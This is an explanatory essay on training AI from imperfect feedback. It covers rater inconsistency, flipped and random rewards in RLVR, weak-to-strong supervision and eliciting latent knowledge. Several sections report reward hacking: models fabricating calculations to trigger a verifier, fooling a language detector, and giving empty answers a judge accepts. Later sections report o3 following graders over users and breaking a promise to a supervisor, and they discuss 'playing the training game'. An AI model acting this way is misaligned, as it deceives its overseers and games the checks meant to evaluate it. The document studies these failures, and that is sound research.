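The usual objection is that this method may rank very little. Each new observation can remove a ranking but never restore one, so asking more often can only reduce what we can conclude. In the kidney study, only five of the 52 people answered all six repeated pairs consistently, so each of the other 47 would have at least one unranked pair. Even on an easy pair, someone who slips 1% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one slip in 20 attempts, and one slip is enough to remove the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard choices made under a misunderstanding. That restores some rankings, but someone then has to decide which choices were mistakes.

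### Changing the rater

An engineer can try to make inconsistent raters easier to learn from, instead of building a learner that copes with them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants learned these rules and then compared short clips of someone playing.

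Raters might judge a clip by its total reward or, as Knox and colleagues proposed, by regret, and the two standards can give opposite answers. For example, one clip might show a player picking up a coin while making three moves away from the destination, and another might show three moves straight towards it. The first has the higher total, −2 against −3, so a rater who judges by total reward prefers it. But it leaves the player five points worse off than the best possible play, while the second loses nothing, so a rater who judges by regret prefers the second.

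Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get raters to use one standard or the other. The table shows whether these raters' choices fitted the intended standard better than a control group's choices did.

| Change | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's total or regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach raters to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | Yes | No clear effect |
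| Reword the question | In some settings | In some settings |

Showing raters the numbers is only a proof of concept, because an engineer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Teaching raters is more practical but can tire them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game exhausted the raters taught to use regret, who reported more trouble focusing than those taught to judge total reward.

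Labels that better fit the learner's assumption didn't always produce a better reward. Labels from raters who had learned to judge regret led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's labels did, but labels from raters who had learned to judge total reward led to comparatively poor play. This may be because labels based on total reward don't determine the reward's zero point.

Payment can also change how raters answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing raters some items twice and tying their pay to how often they agree with themselves. In its analysis, self-agreement is often a better measure of a rater's quality than agreement with an expert, especially when preferences are close to evenly split. But a rater could earn the full payment by always choosing the longer answer.

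Asking raters to confirm their choices may not help much. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters didn't notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, so a person's agreement with a recorded choice is weak evidence that they made it. Reward models trained on unstable labels also showed no visible change on standard quality measures.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. Their experiments can't fully test whether the goals stay the same, because every participant had just learned the same scoring rules. Whether a change in goals matters depends on whose goal the system is supposed to learn. If a company wants raters to apply its safety policy, training them is a sensible way to teach the policy, and their own preferences don't matter.

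If the system is supposed to learn what raters themselves want, training the raters can replace the preferences that their labels were meant to measure. A course that taught raters to value balance might lead the person who scored the neutral reply about Kanye West 87 and then 54 to score it 87 both times. The labels would then be consistent, and the reward model would learn to favour neutral replies. But the data would not show whether this person, if left to think it over without the course, would have decided that the reply was evasive.

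## Rewards flipped or drawn at random

When a rater scores the same reply 87 and then 54, nobody can tell which score was the mistake. Errors in feedback are easier to study in arithmetic, because researchers know every right answer. They can train a language model on sums, add errors to the feedback in a chosen amount and pattern, and measure how much worse the model performs.

Companies use this kind of training, without the deliberate errors, to teach models mathematics and programming. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program called a verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training uses these rewards directly, without a reward model.

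A verifier can give noisy rewards, but the model doesn't have to work out a person's goal from them. The experiments can still show how training responds to wrong rewards, and whether the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. They are less useful for estimating how many human errors a model could tolerate, because that depends on what the model could already do.

### How errors shrink the learning signal

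In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, often 4 to 16. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If every answer gets the same reward, nothing changes.

Let *a* be the share of right answers that the verifier rewards and *b* the share of wrong ones. The index J is the difference, a − b. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that flips a coin, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. If a share s of the group is right, the average reward is sa + (1 − s)b. Subtracting this average from what each kind of answer earns gives

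right answers: a − sa − (1 − s)b = (1 − s)J

wrong answers: b − sa − (1 − s)b = −sJ

With a perfect verifier, the results would be 1 − s and −s, so the verifier's errors multiply both by J. If the verifier flips a share η of its verdicts at random, J is 1 − 2η. Random errors shrink the correct rule's lead by the same factor in Angluin and Laird's theory.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this result to predict how accuracy changes during training. If p is the model's chance of giving a wrong answer, then

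dp/dt = −k (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where k sets the speed of training and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the model only drifts. Below zero, right answers die out and accuracy collapses. Errors change how long this takes but not where it ends. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems, accuracy rose with J above zero and fell with J below it.

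The equation also shows that the outcome depends on the model's starting point. If p is 1, the model never gives a right answer, so training has none to strengthen and p stays at 1. If there are several right ways to answer, all earning the same reward, Rad and colleagues find that the model ends up using whichever it used most at the start.

A model can learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same J. The table gives J/σ for two verifiers with a J of 0.5, a strict one that rejects half of all right answers and a lenient one that accepts half of all wrong answers.

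| Share of answers that are right | No errors | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.01 | 2.29 |

A strict verifier harms a weak model less than a lenient one does, and the reverse is true for a strong model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports a result from the Python tests that fits the pattern for weak models. With J at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors.

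The model fell short of 20.8% in both cases, although according to the theory errors only cause delay. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps. Engineers also often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Gupta and Joshi note that accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J, so training for longer may not close the gap.

### Flipping the rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that every wrong answer to a flipped question earned a reward and every right answer earned nothing. With 40% of questions flipped, J is 0.2, so the signal is a fifth of its normal strength. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. With half the questions flipped, J is zero,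 and the model learned nothing.

A likely reason for this resilience is that the questions require many of the same skills. Careful algebra earns rewards on the 60% of questions with correct rewards and loses them on the other 40%, so it earns more rewards than it loses. The flipped questions reward many different mistakes, which have little in common for the model to learn.

In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and set-up. J therefore predicts the usual direction of learning but not how much a particular model's performance will drop. The evidence also comes mostly from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used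 a version of Qwen.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random flips give the model nothing to exploit, because it can't predict which answers the verifier will misjudge. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random flips with systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built a different fault into the verifier each time. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

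| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word typical of good working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
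| Accepts any answer with a word typical of a bad habit | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did limited damage. OLMo gets most sums right by the end of training, and false rejections harmed its performance more than false acceptances did, as the equation predicts for a strong model. Qwen showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

In the last row, Qwen finished at 0.6%, far below both the 85.6% it reached with a correct verifier and the 20.6% it started with. The rewarded word tended to appear when the model pretended to run a calculation and made up the result, so training strengthened that habit along with the word. In the row above, the rewarded word went with ordinary working, so the model mostly kept doing the calculations properly and added the word. Once nearly every answer contained the word and earned a reward, there were too few differences in reward to learn from, and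 progress stalled.

J can't explain the collapse. This verifier still accepted every right answer, so J could fall to zero but never below it. In a simplified example, 90% of a model's answers use careful working, which is right half the time, and 10% use a trick that is always wrong but always rewarded. The verifier then accepts all the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.82, well above zero. But the average reward is 1 for the trick and 0.5 for careful working, so training spreads the trick until accuracy reaches zero. J doesn't reflect this because it groups all wrong answers together, while training strengthens the kind of answer with the highest average reward.

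Whether a model learns such a trick depends on how it wrote before training. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 different three-word phrases. They recorded how often the untrained model used each phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. For two of the phrases, those answers were worse by almost the same amount. The model had used one in 12.8% of its answers, and rewarding it brought accuracy down to 2%. It had used the other in 5.9%, and accuracy still reached 89% because the model stopped using the phrase before it could spread. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote the word from the table's last row, so the same fault did not harm it.

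The number of errors a verifier makes poorly predicts how much they harm training. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet the models trained with it ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, including almost all the right answers at first, but this only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector.

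Occasional correct feedback helped in some cases. Using a correct verifier at every tenth step allowed a stalled run to progress, though slowly. Preventing a collapse required a correct verifier at every second step, and even then the models usually still produced the trigger alongside proper working.

Faults that arise naturally can be milder than the ones Egashira and colleagues designed. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on Python problems whose standard tests accept some wrong programs every time. In the main experiment, these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems than one trained with much more thorough tests. The wrong programs that earned rewards were mostly mistakes the model already made, and they didn't become more common over 400 steps. Longer training or a more capable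 model might give a different result. Gupta and Joshi report a study with an AI judge as the verifier in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

### Rewards by coin flip

When J is exactly zero, the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this case by rewarding each answer with 50% probability, regardless of what it said. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training can't depend on the answer key. With the same random draws, training would produce the same model even if the key were replaced with a completely different one.

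With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, although the theory predicts that the model would drift. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Shao and colleagues also rewarded only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer. Accuracy then rose by 24.1 points, although these rewards make J negative and the theory predicts collapse. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from these rewards or got worse.

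Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing use of code explains part of the gain. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If both kinds of answer had kept their original accuracy, this increase alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, nearly half the gain.

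The same change would hurt a model that is more accurate without code. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers. Those answers were right 21% of the time, compared with 40% for its answers without code.

Prompting alone could also produce some of the gain. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat better prompting. Measured against the prompted accuracy, the random rewards added about six points.

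### Three explanations

Random rewards favour no answer on average, so something else must explain why the training helped. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the gains from random rewards come from *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Because the limit lets common words gain more probability, it could strengthen the model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, though some runs still improved by chance.

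Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found almost the opposite. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of words, and they calculate that the ordinary part of each update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio doesn't settle whether clipping matters, because under random rewards the ordinary part pushes in a different direction each time and largely cancels out, while a small bias adds up. If the bias were a seventeenth of the size but always pushed the same way, its total effect would match that of the ordinary part after about 300 updates. Their training runs are stronger evidence that clipping doesn't explain the improvement, because they compared training with and without it.

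The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen while training rewarded wrong answers. The model became more confident of the correct MATH-500 answers, as we would expect if it were recalling them, but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo did not show this combination. Yan, Li and colleagues also found neurons in Qwen's middle layers that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the recall.

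Results on newer problems support this view. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems that no model could have memorised.

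The third explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that stronger models benefit more. They found gains in a strong version of Llama, while a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test problems gained much less. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination, since they acknowledge signs of it in that model's base version too. Their theory measures how much of the correct learning signal random rewards remove. In a group of 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 units if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. A perfect verifier would provide the same amounts, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average, however strong the model is. The theory may explain why training a strong model is steadier, but not why the model improves.

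### The same answers and rewards, but different results

A weakness of these comparisons is that each model writes its own answers during training, so a stronger model also trains on better material. Mao and colleagues removed this difference by training two versions of OLMo-2-7B on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's general training on 3.9 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and the other from slightly later, after a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The table shows results on newly generated arithmetic problems for 16 runs of each combination.

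| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. Since the answers and rewards were the same for both versions, the difference must come from the models. The later version reached 80.0% in one run by training on the weaker version's answers, but that was the best of 16 runs, which gained 4.5 points on average. Random rewards produced a few large improvements among many small changes and losses.

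The effect is also unstable, so an engineer couldn't rely on random rewards to improve a model. When models wrote their own answers, this later version gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, because four of its eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. But across twelve versions from that phase of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than ten.

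With correct rewards, the earlier version gained 79.5 points on average, so it was able to learn the task. A much earlier version, trained on 34 billion tokens, gained almost nothing from either kind of reward. Mao and colleagues conclude that a model becomes able to learn from correct rewards before it can improve without them.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the instructions in the prompt. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless random text and again rewarded the answers at random. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem step by step, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction, which contains no facts about arithmetic, prompts the model to write as it does when solving problems, and random updates sometimes strengthen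 that behaviour.

It is still unclear how these rewards improve accuracy. One possibility is that training makes the model choose its most likely words more consistently. When Egashira and colleagues made an untrained Qwen model choose less randomly, its accuracy on sums rose from 20.6% to 53.3%. However, Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve in runs where the model's choices became more varied, so greater consistency can't explain every gain.

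### From skills to goals

Random rewards rule out no goals, so they leave the version space unchanged. When the models changed anyway, the direction came from their existing tendencies, the instructions and the training method. This inductive bias was strong enough to give Qwen almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. When some rewards are flipped, the feedback still points in the right direction on balance, but Llama's collapse suggests that a model's tendencies also affect whether it can learn from a weak signal.

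A model that has read millions of worked solutions has habits that often lead to right answers, so strengthening those habits often raises its score. Nothing similar ensures that its habits match what its designers want. A model trained on human writing has also learned to flatter, to persuade and to sound more certain than the evidence warrants, and random rewards could strengthen any of these habits. Higher scores after random rewards therefore don't show that a capable model will recover its designers' goal from poor feedback.

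Human errors such as a preference for long answers also resemble the faults in Egashira and colleagues' verifier more than they resemble random flips, because a model can learn to trigger them. A capable model may even learn to predict the grader's judgments instead of learning the intended goal. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of learning from preferences in which errors that depended on features of the items sometimes badly weakened a method designed to withstand noise.

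The arithmetic experiments also had an answer key, so the researchers could tell that Qwen had improved in one run and collapsed in another. Engineers who train a chatbot to be helpful can usually check it only against more human judgments. If random rewards strengthened a chatbot's habit of padding its answers, raters who favour length would judge that it had improved.

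## A strong model taught by a weaker one

People who grade chatbots make mistakes too, and a capable model may learn to predict those mistakes. The labels then fit two goals, giving good answers and giving answers the grader will approve. Both goals lead to the same behaviour when the grader is right, but the second fits the labels better when the grader is predictably wrong.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and people train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It could learn to report what its own predictions imply (*direct translation*) or what a person watching the video would believe (*human simulation*). If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, people who label the video will say the diamond is still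 there. The human simulator will give the same answer, but the direct translator will say the diamond is gone.

### What 50 mistakes can do

Suppose raters mark 1,000 chatbot answers as correct or incorrect. They label 950 correctly but wrongly approve all 50 incorrect answers that cite an impressive source. The intended goal is correctness, while the approval goal is "correct, or cites an impressive source". The table shows how many labels each goal fits, both in this case and if the 50 errors were random.

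| Goal | Errors follow the citations | Errors are random |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 950 | 950 |
| Approval | 1,000 | About 905 |

When the errors are random, the approval goal still reverses the verdict on 50 answers, but only two or three of those reversals match a mistaken label, and the rest contradict correct labels. A learner could fit all 1,000 labels only by memorising the exceptions, which would not help it judge new answers.

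When the errors in the feedback depend on the citations, a learner that allows no errors keeps only the approval goal. A learner that tolerates 5% errors keeps both goals, so its inductive bias determines which one it adopts.

A learner that weighs goals by probability needs a much stronger bias to choose correctness. If it assumes that 5% of labels are wrong at random, each label is 19 times as probable under a goal that agrees with it as under one that doesn't. Fifty errors then favour approval by a factor of 19⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁴. If the learner halves a goal's weight for every extra bit of complexity, correctness has to be at least 212 bits simpler to win. With 10,000 labels and the same share of errors, it has to be 2,124 bits simpler, so collecting more of the same feedback makes the problem worse.

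Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* applies the argument to reinforcement learning. An AI trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have earned more reward by hiding evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun than by reporting it. Cotra calls the strategy of doing whatever earns reward "playing the training game". Honesty can earn at most as much reward as this strategy, and only if training contains no situation where the model could see that dishonesty would earn more.

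Using many kinds of graders might make their errors cancel out. Cold Takes' *Appendices* acknowledge that this could help, because a model that doesn't know who is grading can't cater to one person's views. But the model might guess from context who the grader is, and flattery works on almost everyone.

One objection to this whole line of argument, raised in *Article review discovering latent knowledge*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that reward strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded behaviour. A flaw in the grading therefore doesn't automatically produce a model that exploits it. The arithmetic experiments partly support this, because some exploitable faults led to collapse and others did not. The 10⁶⁴ figure describes a learner that considers every goal and weighs them all correctly. Neural network training may never reach the best-fitting goal, so we need experiments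 to find out what it does reach.

### A small model grades and a large one learns

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiments of this kind, which were run at OpenAI. The researchers wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems were available to test, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the AI.

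They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and the large model, the student, trained on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

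Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or about 42%, where 0% would mean it only matched its supervisor.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now far behind the best models. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

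| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | A term that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

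Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the results were weakest on the task most like learning a goal from human feedback. Burns and colleagues also treated the human preferences in that task as the correct labels, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would only have learned to predict people's choices as well as the large model can, including any mistakes people share.

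The confidence term rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly reduced performance for smaller students. The method relies on the student's initial predictions being better than the supervisor's labels. If a student already tended to predict approval, the term would strengthen that tendency.

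The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 more points of the gap on language tasks and about five on human preferences, but finding that peak required the correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, recovering none of the gap.

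### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This might be because capable models naturally ignore their supervisors' errors, or because a small model's errors are hard for a large one to predict. Burns and colleagues tested the second possibility by changing the errors while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same.

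In one test, the supervisor judged answers to science questions using only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy its judgments exactly. The student did hardly any better than the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did much better than the labels it was trained on. They then added random flips to the supervisor's labels. The student roughly recovered the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

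In another test, the errors were on the longest questions. Students picked up this pattern much faster than they picked up a small model's natural mistakes. These results show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing supervisors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) recommends choosing them by what the student inherits.

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivial to copy. They added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's own.

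| Training method | Gap recovered, original questions | Gap recovered, verdict included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 20% | 0.2% |
| With the confidence term | About 80% | 4.6% |

A model that can predict human graders' verdicts from a question has much the same information as if the verdicts were written into it. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting these verdicts because they learn from human writing, whereas the students in these experiments had little practice at predicting small language models. Human errors may therefore be easier to imitate than the errors tested in the experiments, which would make the main results too optimistic.

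The paper's second reason for caution is that the students had probably seen tasks like these, with good human answers, in pretraining. Knowledge beyond what people can demonstrate may therefore be harder to draw out. The image experiment is some evidence against this worry, because its students did better than their supervisor even though they had never seen a label for any image before training.

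### When a student can do better than its teacher

A model trained on a teacher's labels can become more accurate than the teacher if each knows things the other doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70%. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both can answer 45, only the teacher can answer another 25, and only the student can answer another 15. Between them they can answer 85, so a score of 75 is possible. If the teacher already knew everything the student knew, they could answer only 70 between them.

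A student can also improve on its teacher because it is unable to copy the teacher's mistakes. Suppose it can express the correct answers but not the teacher's exact ones, so it settles for the closest match. Under standard mathematical conditions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where errors are average squared distances from the truth and the misfit is the average squared distance between student and teacher. If the teacher's error is 25 and the misfit is 16, the student's error is at most 9. If the student can copy the teacher exactly, the misfit is zero and the formula promises no improvement. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews results of this kind and studies a simple teacher and a more flexible student.

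Other theories give the student a different advantage, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three: greater capacity, stronger penalties on complicated solutions, and early stopping. It then removes all three by using a student that is no more powerful than its teacher and trains until it fits every label. This student can still differ from the teacher, because a limited number of labels doesn't provide enough information to reproduce the teacher exactly.

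Early stopping helps when the student learns the truth faster than it learns the teacher's mistakes. In the simplest case, a network trained for time t learns a share 1 − e^(−λt) of each pattern in the labels, where λ is how fast it learns that pattern. Suppose λ is 1 for the correct pattern and 0.01 for the teacher's mistakes. At time 5, the student has learned 99% of the correct pattern and only 5% of the mistakes. By time 500, it has learned more than 99% of both. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes a similar cutoff, in which the student copies the teacher's useful patterns while the other patterns barely change.

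That teacher's only fault was its limited size. A rater's preference for long answers is a simple pattern, and if a network learned it as quickly as the intended goal, stopping training early would not produce a network that had learned the goal without the preference.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) splits a teacher's error into *variance*, which would change if the teacher had learned from a different sample, and statistical *bias*, which would remain. When variance dominates, a suitable student's error can always fall faster with more data than the teacher's does. The student can also reduce bias, but only under further conditions.

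Bias matters most for the approval argument, and the results on it are less hopeful. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its setting, briefly training a base model on weak labels doesn't lead to the correct answer even with unlimited data, because both the base model and the labels are biased. If the base model's estimates are 2 too high and the labels are 4 too high, any weighted average of the two is between 2 and 4 too high. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), recent theory shows that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets students correct them. The paper proposes learning when to trust the teacher. For human feedback, this would require evidence about where people go wrong that doesn't come from their own labels.

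These theories are mostly about networks far simpler than a chatbot, so their exact rates may not carry over. But the theories and the experiments both indicate that a student's advantage depends on its teacher's errors being hard to learn.

### Models that act on what the grader wants

A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes need not have any concept of a grader. For example, it may have learned only that answers with citations are good. A more capable model could learn the general goal of pleasing whoever grades it. That goal would also affect its behaviour in situations where nobody made a mistake during training.

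In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this general goal. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers act identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy's documents claimed that graders reward a compact style of Python code and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it believes graders reward, the model is following graders over users.

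Using both preferences was important because when the researchers invented a preference for only one party, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. A change in a model's behaviour therefore didn't show whom it was following.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed style more strongly. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so the effect was specific to the grader.

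Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. It mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents also claimed that leadership wanted the task finished.

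We can't tell from these results whether errors in o3's grading caused the change, because a model could also learn to follow an accurate grader. A comparison with models trained to cheat on tests bears more directly on that question. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred loop style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Training on exploitable rewards therefore strengthened reward-seeking in both models.

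When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party. But a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. If the method exaggerates reward-seeking, the comparisons between early and late versions should be affected less than the individual scores, because both versions went through the same procedure.

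Models also write about their graders while they reason. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3 reasoned more about how tasks are graded or overseen as its capabilities training progressed, including in games. Replying to *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical post about the study, the researchers pointed out that successful cheating stayed very rare in the training environments and said they don't consider such reasoning harmful in itself. A model can also mention a grader without acting on it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) therefore scores separately whether a model's reasoning mentions the grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to comply.

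Safety training may reduce this tendency or only hide it. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than the versions saved during training. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw reasoning about rewards increase when capabilities training followed safety training. They did not study this in depth. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model's compliance depend more on oversight, even when the training doesn't reward scheming.

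### Which goal is easier to find

One hope is that pretraining has already taught a model what people mean by a correct or helpful answer. Feedback would then only have to identify this concept, and a few wrong labels shouldn't matter much. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea for reward models, treating weak labels as a way to draw out features the strong model already has.

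Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from a language model's internal activity. The classifier reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on a weak supervisor's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's. But training the classifier still required correct labels.

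Pretraining also teaches a model what people tend to believe and where they go wrong. Cotra argues that a model that has read many papers about reinforcement learning may understand reward before its own reward training begins. Christiano and colleagues worry that honest reporting could even be harder to learn than simulating a person's judgment. An advanced AI might describe the world in terms unlike ours, so translating its knowledge into a statement such as "the diamond is in the room" could be very complicated. Simulating a person's judgment would require only a model of that person.

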